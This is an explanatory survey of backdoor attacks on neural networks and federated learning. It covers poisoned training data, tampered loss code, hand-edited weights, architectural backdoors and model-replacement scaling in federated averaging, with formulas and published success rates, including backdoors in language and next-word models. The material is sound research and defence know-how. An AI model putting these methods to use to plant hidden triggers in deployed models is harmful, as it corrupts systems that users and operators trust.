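# Backdoor attacks on neural networks and federated learning, and removing backdoors without detecting them

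## What a backdoor is and who can plant one

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or small change known to the attacker, the model gives an output the attacker chose, called the target label. Most research concerns neural networks that classify inputs, such as image classifiers, though researchers have also planted backdoors in language models, speech systems and malware detectors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the first demonstrations. Its classifier of US street signs labelled a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on signs without the sticker.

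An example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) motivates much of the theory. A bank hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. Before accepting the classifier, the bank tests it on applications that Snoogle never had and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor with which a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. Snoogle can then sell "profile cleaning", in which it tells customers which digits to change.

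Triggers come in several forms. The sticker in *BadNets* is static, meaning the same pattern works on every sign. A dynamic trigger varies with the input. Snoogle's may be dynamic, so a change that works for one applicant might not work for another. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls a backdoor semantic if it responds to a feature already present in unmodified inputs, so nobody has to add a trigger. One of its examples is an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

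### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target label. Write $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $y_t$ for the target label, $D$ for the test set and $D'$ for the part of $D$ whose true label is not $y_t$. Then

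$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=y_t],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a backdoored model is tested on 10,000 ordinary images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and labels 9,200 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 92%. The trigger is then stamped on the 9,000 images from outside the target class, and the model gives 8,910 of these the target label, so the attack success rate is 99%.

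Leaving out the target class, as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) also does, keeps the second number from being inflated. If the count included all 10,000 stamped images, a clean model with 92% accuracy on every class would score about 9% just by recognising the target class. Even with that class excluded, a clean model can score above zero because it confuses similar classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures this baseline by training on clean labels and then adding the trigger. It found that 0.1% of truck images were classified as deer, but 6.1% of dog images were classified as cats. A defence that reduces the success rate of a dog-to-cat backdoor to 6% has therefore done about all it could, while a 6% rate for a truck-to-deer backdoor would mean that part of the backdoor remains.

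Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little separately. A broken model that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of zero, unless that label is the attacker's target. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Of those at AI conferences, about 65% gave the attack success rate but only 48% gave clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. The reviewers also ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image benchmark with 1,000 classes, and several reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero.

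### Why a test on held-out data does not reveal the backdoor

Gu and colleagues include a check like the bank's in their definition of the attack. The user accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker's model must reach that threshold and, whenever the trigger is present, give a different output from the one an honestly trained model would give. These two requirements hardly conflict, because accuracy on held-out data is an average over ordinary inputs, almost none of which contain the trigger.

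Some arithmetic makes the point. If one application in a million carries the trigger by accident, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of containing even one. Should one turn up, it would look like a single mistake among the 800 or so that a model with 92% accuracy makes anyway. Snoogle doesn't need to see the bank's test set for this to work, and a test set ten times as large would change little. The bank would have to know the trigger in order to test for it. For the same reason the bank cannot compute the attack success rate of its own classifier: that number is available to researchers, who plant the backdoor themselves and hold the trigger. (Access to the weights need not help either. For some training methods Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one.)

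### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. From the outside, this can look just like a triggered input. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries between a model's classes, while a backdoor attack moves those boundaries.

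Backdoors triggered by pixels seem to have more advantages over adversarial examples than Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow. They point out that the attacker has to interfere both in training and with the input, while an adversarial example works on an untouched model. But Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in their survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, that one trigger works on practically any input and on any model that has learned from the poisoned data, while adversarial changes meant to work that widely are less effective. Anyone with enough skill can also look for adversarial examples, whereas in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, using the backdoor to change the model's answer takes a secret key. Their backdoors also need a smaller change to the input. For an input of $d$ numbers, the change is of the order of $d^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$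 is a small positive constant, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ for naturally occurring adversarial examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constant factors, that is 2.5 compared with 100.

Semantic backdoors have no counterpart among adversarial examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Once a model with the backdoor is in the cars, he has nothing more to do, whereas without it he would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards.

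It also follows that eliminating adversarial examples would not eliminate backdoors. As Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks are meant to recognise inputs with particular properties and treat them differently, and a backdoor's trigger is another such property.

Backdoor attacks are a kind of poisoning, which means interfering with a model's training. The older form of poisoning aims to make a model bad at its job. For instance, attackers put long runs of words from legitimate mail into their spam, so that a spam filter trained on it began to flag legitimate mail. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this availability poisoning and notes that the usual performance metrics tend to expose it, because accuracy drops sharply. Backdoor attacks are designed to avoid that drop. NIST also distinguishes them from targeted poisoning, which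 uses no trigger and changes the prediction on a few inputs picked in advance. The boundary between backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning is less firm than in NIST's taxonomy. NIST states that backdoor attacks require control over both training and test data, but the racing-stripe backdoor requires no control over test data. A broader definition includes such cases by counting as a backdoor any planted behaviour confined to inputs that the attacker chooses or alters.

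### Four positions from which to attack

What an attacker can do depends on which part of training is within reach, so a short account of training is needed first. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's predictions on the training examples lie from the correct labels. Gradient descent takes a small batch $b$ of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient $\nabla\ell$), and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

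$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many batches and usually several passes through the data. The procedure lowers the loss on whatever examples it receives. If some of them pair a sticker with a wrong label, relying on the sticker is an easy way to fit them.

The first attacker controls some of the training data and nothing else. This may be anyone who can place pictures or text where a web crawler will collect them. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, and Abad and colleagues found that defence papers most often test rates of 1% and 5%. Sometimes the attacker also sets the labels. If someone else does the labelling, the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. When the target is a malware classifier,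 for example, attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the labels. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic, though they typically need more poisoned examples.

Snoogle has much more freedom because it controls the whole training run. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network's architecture and receives weights in return. The trainer may add examples, change the learning rate or write the weights by hand, as long as the network has the prescribed architecture and meets the accuracy threshold. Someone who tampers with the training software gets some of this power without being the trainer, and even a little can be enough to plant a backdoor. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data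 and corrupts only the random numbers the algorithm draws.

A third attacker controls the weights that the user receives, typically because the user downloads a pre-trained model from a public repository. This attacker doesn't need to train a model from scratch. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that embed a backdoor in a finished model without access to its original training data. However, users normally fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own data, and the backdoor has to survive that. The backdoor in the street-sign experiment partly survived. After Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

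The fourth position exists only in federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for data such as the text people type on their phones. The data stay on the phones, or clients, and a central server combines what the clients learn. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes as follows:

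1. The server picks $m$ clients at random and sends each the current shared model $G^t$.
2. Each client $i$ runs gradient descent on its own data, starting from $G^t$, and arrives at a local model $L_i^{t+1}$.
3. The client returns its local model or, equivalently, its client update $L_i^{t+1} - G^t$.
4. The server averages what it receives into the next shared model $G^{t+1}$.

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the training examples. With $n_i$ examples on client $i$ and $N$ on all the clients taking part, the new model is

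$$G^{t+1} = \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{N}\,L_i^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\bigr),$$

where the two forms agree because the weights $n_i/N$ add up to one. Work on backdoors often uses the simpler version of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which treats all clients alike:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\bigr).$$

Here $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is a global learning rate that the server sets. If $\eta = n/m$, the new model is the average of the $m$ local models. With 100 clients in a round, each update then has a weight of 1/100.

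An attacker who has taken over one phone controls its data, its training procedure and the weights it sends back, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot change the averaging rule or control the other clients. The phone's update counts for only one hundredth of the average, but the rule doesn't limit the size of an update. In an attack called model replacement, the attacker scales up the phone's update until it outweighs the rest. The server may also be unable to inspect individual updates, because many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the client updates. They use it because a single update can leak the client's training data.

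### Detecting, preventing and removing

Defences have three aims, which papers sometimes conflate. Detection aims to determine whether a model contains a backdoor, or whether a training example or input carries a trigger. Prevention acts before or during training to keep backdoors out of the model, for instance by filtering the data or limiting how much one client can contribute. Removal changes a finished model, or the way the user queries it, so that the trigger stops working. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed act after training and 33% during it.

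The bank can do little to prevent a backdoor, because Snoogle does the training. In principle, the bank could demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran an agreed algorithm correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as far harder when the provider supplies the expertise as well as the computers. The bank could also try to detect a backdoor, but it might discard a good classifier after a false alarm or deploy a backdoored one after a miss.

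The taxonomy of Abad and colleagues defines removal as a step that follows detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, separate the two. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to handwashing, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The bank would likewise put every classifier it buys through the same procedure, whether or not it has reason to suspect the seller.

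Such a procedure has to be nearly harmless to models without a backdoor, since it will run on many of them. There is little evidence on this, as most of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues do not discuss what their defence does to such models. The bank also cannot tell whether the procedure worked, because it cannot measure the attack success rate before or after. Its confidence has to rest on a proof about the procedure or on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

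## Planting a backdoor through training data, training code or weights

A poisoned training set contains two kinds of example, and gradient descent lowers the loss on both. Let $C$ be the clean examples, $P$ the images to which the attacker adds the trigger and the target label, and $\rho$ the poison rate. If $\ell(w;x,y)$ is the loss of a network with weights $w$ on a single example, the loss over the whole set is

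$$L(w) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell(w;x,y) \;+\; \rho\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\ell(w;T(x),y_t).$$

A toy model shows why a network can make both terms small at once. One unit outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the network adds $a$ times this output to its score for the target label. Let $m$ be the strongest other class's lead over the target label, based on the rest of the image. Counting only those two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a poisoned image is $\ln(1+e^{m-a})$. With $m=5$, it falls from about 5 at $a=0$ to 0.007 at $a=10$. The clean term doesn't change, because the unit outputs 0 on clean images.

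The slope of the poisoned loss is $-1/(1+e^{a-m})$, so at the start each poisoned image pushes $a$ up with a strength of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. No clean image pushes $a$ down, which is why a low poison rate can be enough. A single trigger detector handles all the poisoned images, which the network would otherwise have to memorise one by one. The detector also works on images the network has never seen.

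Real networks seem to do something similar. In a backdoored network for recognising handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image) that responded specifically to the trigger. Their street-sign network had no such filters, possibly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in a late layer fired only when the trigger was present.

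The two terms conflict when the trigger also occurs in clean data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that white pixels make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. A semantic trigger always has this problem to some degree because it occurs in unmodified inputs, so it must be rare for the model to stay accurate. Adding more poisoned data can also reduce accuracy on clean images, as it did in the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues.

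### Patches and blended patterns with altered labels

The attack in *BadNets* is the simplest. Gu and colleagues copied random training images, put the trigger on the copies, changed their labels and added them to the training set. In one experiment, they trained the network to classify every digit with bright pixels in the corner as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked on over 99% of triggered digits. The error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the poisoned images. In a separate test of poison rates, the attack still succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

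The results on street signs varied more. Each of the three triggers tested made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A yellow square and a picture of a flower barely affected average accuracy on clean images, but a picture of a bomb reduced it from 90.0% to 87.1%.

An attacker can succeed by poisoning far less than 10% of the training set. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training and has little reason to limit the number of poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They needed only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set.

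However, the altered labels make the poisoned images easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst included about 20 poisoned images, whereas 300 picked at random would include fewer than one on average. Anyone looking through the 300 worst would see plainly wrong labels. Poison with altered labels is also often the easiest kind for automatic filters to catch, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

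Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, kept the altered labels but made the trigger hard to see. They blended a pattern $k$ into the whole image:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x.$$

The attacker can use a low blend ratio $\alpha$ in the training images, which somebody might inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In a test on a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, the attacker added 115 images blended with random noise at a ratio of 0.2. The trigger made the recogniser identify 97.43% of faces as the target person at a ratio of 0.5, but only 53.74% at the ratio used in training. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

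The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the training set. An average person in this set has about 470 images, so for an average target, roughly a fifth of the images with that label would be poisoned. The poison rate for the whole set can be much lower than the rate in the targeted class, especially when there are many classes.

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. When they pasted medium-sized purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces, the model mistook about 90% of faces with those sunglasses for the target. When five volunteers wore real sunglasses in front of a camera, the attack worked every time for two of them with 40 poisoned training images, but for the other three it still sometimes failed with 200.

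### Poison with correct labels

An attacker can avoid suspicious labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, but this failed when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The toy model explains the failure. On a correctly labelled image the target label is already ahead, say by 5, so $m=-5$. The push on $a$ is then 0.0067, about 150 times weaker than for the mislabelled image above. Learning the trigger would barely reduce the loss, because the network can already classify the image without it.

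Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger. Their more effective method uses adversarial examples. With a separate model whose weights are $\theta$, the attacker looks for the small change that most increases the loss on the correct label:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\ell(\theta;x',y_t).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still agrees with the label. But the changed image gives the network evidence for a wrong class, so $m$ rises and the trigger becomes useful again. Merely degrading the image works less well. A little random noise typically helped the attack, but a lot harmed it. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that a network can classify a nearly featureless image with only a weak link between trigger and label, and the real features of an ordinary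 photograph then outweigh that link.

With a faint trigger in all four corners, 300 poisoned images (6% of one class and 0.6% of the training set) were enough for a successful attack. Success varied by class, but wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, a fully visible one at test time worked nearly always. Clean accuracy stayed at 92%. The four corners matter because training software commonly crops and flips images at random, which made a trigger in a single corner almost useless.

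Two further observations suggest that the network relies on the trigger to classify these images. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned images was no higher than on clean ones, but it stayed high on the same images with the trigger removed. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the network misclassified that whole class whenever the trigger was missing.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poison and succeed less often than attacks with altered labels. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception, a clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set and requires access only to representative examples of the target class. This rate is a third of what Turner and colleagues used for the patch with altered labels. According to the review by Abad and colleagues, defence papers most often test rates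 of 1% and 5%, so defences that work at those rates may not work against attacks this sparse.

### Triggers that depend on the image

Another disadvantage of a patch that works on every image is that a defender can search for it. If one small pattern makes the classifier label any image "speed limit", an optimisation over clean images may find that pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) therefore gave every image its own trigger. A second network, the generator, produces a pattern for each image, and the attacker trains it together with the classifier.

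Left alone, the generator would settle on one pattern for all images. Nguyen and Tran prevented this by penalising similar triggers for dissimilar images. They also added a third term to the classifier's loss:

$$L = (1-\rho-\rho')\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{trigger}} + \rho'\,L_{\text{near miss}}.$$

A near miss here is an image that has a trigger made for a different image and keeps its correct label. The classifier has to learn whether the trigger matches the image, which is harder than spotting a patch. With 10% of the training examples triggered and another 10% near misses, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.32% and clean accuracy was 94.65%. Accuracy on near misses was lower, at 88.16%, so triggers made for other images still caused some additional errors.

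In *WaNet*, the same two researchers (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaced the added pattern with a distortion. They warped the whole image slightly and smoothly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, and used the same warp every time. Training on warped and relabelled images produced a backdoor, but the network had learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, because they were easier to learn, and an existing detector could find them. Near misses solved this problem too. These were images with a randomly altered warp and the correct label, so the artefacts no longer predicted the target label.

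Nguyen and Tran warped and relabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples and used another 20% as near misses. The attack success rate was 99.55%, and accuracy on clean images was 94.15%. People could often see the warp, so calling the trigger imperceptible, as Nguyen and Tran do, is too strong. When asked to tell warped images from clean ones, people were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four older kinds of trigger, they were wrong at most 7.7% of the time.

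*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) classifies both attacks as data poisoning, but Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker with total control over training. The input-aware attack needs this control because its generator has to learn alongside the classifier. Neither result shows what an attacker could achieve only by posting warped images on the web.

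### Malicious training code

An attacker who can alter the training software does not need to poison any data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed only the code that computes the loss. During training, this code takes clean examples, makes triggered copies of them in memory and returns

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

This is again the two-term loss, except that the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ take the place of $1-\rho$ and $\rho$. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model, and so cannot find good weights by trial and error. The code has to choose them as it runs. It computes the gradient of each loss and solves

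$$\min_{\alpha_0,\alpha_1\ge 0,\;\alpha_0+\alpha_1=1}\;\bigl\|\alpha_0\nabla\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\nabla\ell_{\text{backdoor}}\bigr\|^2,$$

which gives the shortest vector that any mixture of the two gradients can produce. Unless this vector is zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses. The choice made a modest difference in a test with a reader of two-digit numbers, which the backdoor made add or multiply the digits. Accuracy on the main task was 96.0% with weights chosen this way and 94.5% with fixed ones.

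Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were the first to demonstrate backdoors on ImageNet. A nine-pixel pattern made the model classify images as "hen" 99% of the time. Clean accuracy was 65.3% with or without the backdoor when they trained from scratch, and it stayed at 69.1% when they fine-tuned an existing model. A single pixel worked equally often but lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

The code can also plant behaviour more complicated than a fixed wrong label. One model counted the faces in a photograph, but when a particular pixel was turned off, it identified which of four chosen people was present, with 62% accuracy. Another, built on a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative, and had a semantic backdoor that made it label reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. It labelled 98% of those reviews positive, compared with 53% for the model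 without a backdoor.

Inspecting the training data won't reveal this attack, because the data are clean. A careful reviewer could find it in the code. Automated tests were unlikely to catch it in 2020, when those in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but users can notice this only if they know how much a run without the attack would take with the same hardware and settings. The attacker can reduce the overhead by waiting until training has nearly finished or by interfering with only some of the batches.

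### Edited weights and altered architectures

Someone who holds the finished weights can change them directly. Gu and colleagues did this on a small scale to help their street-sign backdoor survive retraining. They scaled up the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered the retrained Swedish classifier's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

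Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, plant the backdoor by editing the model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Their attack success rates were above 96% on four datasets and four network architectures. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which anyone who uploads a model to a public repository has. The attack leaves no poisoned images or suspicious training code, so an investigator could find evidence only in the weights or the model's behaviour. Hong and colleagues argue that editing the weights directly makes the attack more flexible than poisoning, and they used it to evade many of the defences that existed at the time.

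In every attack so far, the network has the architecture the user expects. Gu and colleagues note that planting a backdoor would be easy without this constraint. The attacker could add a second network alongside the first to look for the trigger, and a final layer that switches to the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Architectural backdoors similarly build part of the mechanism into the network's design. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) describes earlier work by Bober-Irizar and colleagues in which the attacker designs a trigger detector by hand, builds it into the architecture and activates it with poisoned training data. The 2022 paper excludes such poisoning and uses triggers that vary with the input, which it describes as easier to build into an architecture and harder to detect.

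An architectural attack works only if the user adopts the attacker's design. Part of the backdoor lies outside the weights, so retraining the weights does not remove that part. The user can inspect the design but may not recognise what an odd component is for, because modern networks have many components whose purpose is not obvious.

### Results on newer image models

In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues tested a weight-editing attack called Sparse Backdoor on three kinds of image classifier, including a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The attack changes only the last, fully connected layers of a finished model and is designed to make detection computationally infeasible. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 99.5% on a simple convolutional network, 93.5% on ResNet-18 (a convolutional network common in this research)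 and 99.6% on the vision transformer, so the newer architecture offered no protection. However, all the images were small, which makes these results weaker evidence about large models trained on full-sized photographs.

The attack reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, considerably more than most of the older attacks. A buyer who knows how accurate a model without a backdoor should be might well reject a classifier that falls 8 points short, but someone who downloads a model from a repository often doesn't know this.

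## Planting a backdoor through federated learning

A client that only trains on poisoned data and submits the resulting model has little effect, because the server combines that model with everyone else's. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, the server averages their models equally, and the backdoor requires raising one weight of the shared model from 0.50 to 0.80. If the attacker submits 0.80 and the other nine clients submit values around 0.50, the new shared value is about 0.53. The other weights that the backdoor depends on also move only about a tenth of the required distance.

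Later rounds then weaken what remains of the backdoor. The honest clients have no triggered examples, so their updates gradually overwrite the attacker's changes. Neural networks generally get worse at a task when they continue training without it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a single poisoned update had little effect. They used 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and let one attacker into a single round after the model had converged. On four image benchmarks, the attack success rate averaged between 0.07% and 2.7%, which may be no more than ordinary confusion between classes. When the attacker took part in every round for 200 rounds, the averages ranged from 86% to 99%. But a server that picks clients at random would rarely pick the same one that often.

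### Model replacement

Model replacement, the attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, needs only one round. The attacker scales up the update to make up for its small weight in the average, $\eta/n$. Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to receive, and let the attacker be the last of the $m$ clients in the round, submitting $\tilde L_m$. For the next shared model to equal $X$, we need

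$$X = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\Bigl[(\tilde L_m - G^t) + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i^{t+1}-G^t)\Bigr].$$

Solving for the attacker's submission gives

$$\tilde L_m = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X-G^t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i^{t+1}-G^t).$$

The attacker cannot see the last sum. Near the end of training, however, the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel, so the attacker can leave the sum out:

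$$\tilde L_m \approx G^t + \gamma\,(X-G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}.$$

The scaling factor $\gamma$ is the inverse of the attacker's weight in the average. With ten clients averaged equally, $\gamma = 10$, so the attacker submits $0.50 + 10 \times 0.30 = 3.50$ for the weight above. If the other nine values average 0.50, the new shared value is $(3.50 + 9 \times 0.50)/10 = 0.80$.

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Putting the approximate submission back into the averaging rule gives

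$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(L_i^{t+1}-G^t),$$

which is the attacker's model plus whatever the honest clients would have contributed anyway. If the nine honest values average 0.52 instead of 0.50, the result is 0.818. The scaling factor doesn't have to be exact either. A factor of 5 would move the shared value to 0.65, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors well below $n/\eta$ still gave high attack success rates.

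Since $X$ replaces the model for everyone, it must also do the main task well. The attacker therefore starts from the current shared model and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, using a lower learning rate than the honest clients to keep $X$ close to the shared model. If the server inspects updates, the attacker can add a second term to the loss that penalises whatever the server's checks flag as unusual.

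### Experiments on images and next-word prediction

For their image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and set $\eta = 1$, which makes $\gamma = 100$. They tried to make the model label three kinds of car as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Only the attacker had images with these features. After one attacker took part in one round, the attack success rate rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually over the next 95 rounds. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. Without scaling, poisoning the data did not plant the backdoor.

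These rates come from very few photographs. CIFAR-10 has 12 to 30 images with each feature, so the researchers held out three images of each feature and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. They also tried a pixel-pattern backdoor, which they could test on any image. Model replacement planted it too, while data poisoning left the success rate at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset.

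Nguyen and colleagues obtained similar results with patches of eight shapes. Scaling the single update by 100 raised the average success rate to about 99% or more on all four benchmarks. For every patch, the scaled results they report for Fashion-MNIST are identical to those for CIFAR-10, so one set may be a copying error. On three benchmarks the rate fell towards zero within 100 rounds, but on CIFAR-10 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds and reached nearly 70%.

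Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar dip and recovery on CIFAR-10. They suggest that an attacker using a low learning rate finds a backdoored model close to the current one, but most of the models around that one lack the backdoor, so the honest clients soon move the shared model away from it. Because the attack has already shifted the model toward the backdoor, later training is likely to reach another model that contains it.

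The next-word experiments are closer to a real use of federated learning, suggesting words on a phone's keyboard. Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 in each round. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A single scaled update again brought the success rate to almost 100%. Backdoors lasted longer when the beginning was unusual and the last word common, probably because honest users' posts also contain common phrases, which overwrite the backdoor. Even one that suggested "Jeep" after "like driving" worked for more than 20 rounds. A single update could also plant ten backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while reducing accuracy on ordinary text by less than 1%.

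An attacker who controls several clients has more chances to take part in training. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well over 100 rounds as data poisoning with 20%. In next-word prediction, model replacement reached an average success rate of 50% with 0.01% of the users (eight accounts), while data poisoning needed 2.5% (about 2,000 accounts). The paper's introduction gives the data poisoning figure as 400 accounts, so data poisoning needed somewhere between 50 and 260 times as many accounts as model replacement.

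How long a backdoor lasts depends on when the attacker plants it. Early in training, all clients are learning the same common patterns, so their updates point in similar directions and add up. This makes the honest term in the last equation large, which pulls the shared model away from $X$ in the round of the attack. Similar updates in the following rounds then overwrite the backdoor. Later in training, each update mostly reflects what is unusual about one client's data, and the updates largely cancel. When a next-word prediction model was trained for 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. The attacker cannot choose the round, but operators often keep training a model after it has converged, for as long as it is in use.

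### Rare inputs and rarely changed weights

Unlike the image backdoors, the next-word backdoors did not dip and recover. About 94% of the next-word model's weights represent individual words, and a client changes only the weights for words in its own data. If few honest users type the trigger words, few updates change the weights that store the backdoor. Two later attacks were designed around this principle.

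In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) described edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that look easy but hardly ever occur in training or test data, such as a digit in a handwriting style that almost nobody uses. Honest clients hold so few of these inputs that their training seldom corrects the wrong label. With careful tuning, the attack worked in image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis. The researchers also proved that, in the general case, a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which is itself a major unsolved problem.

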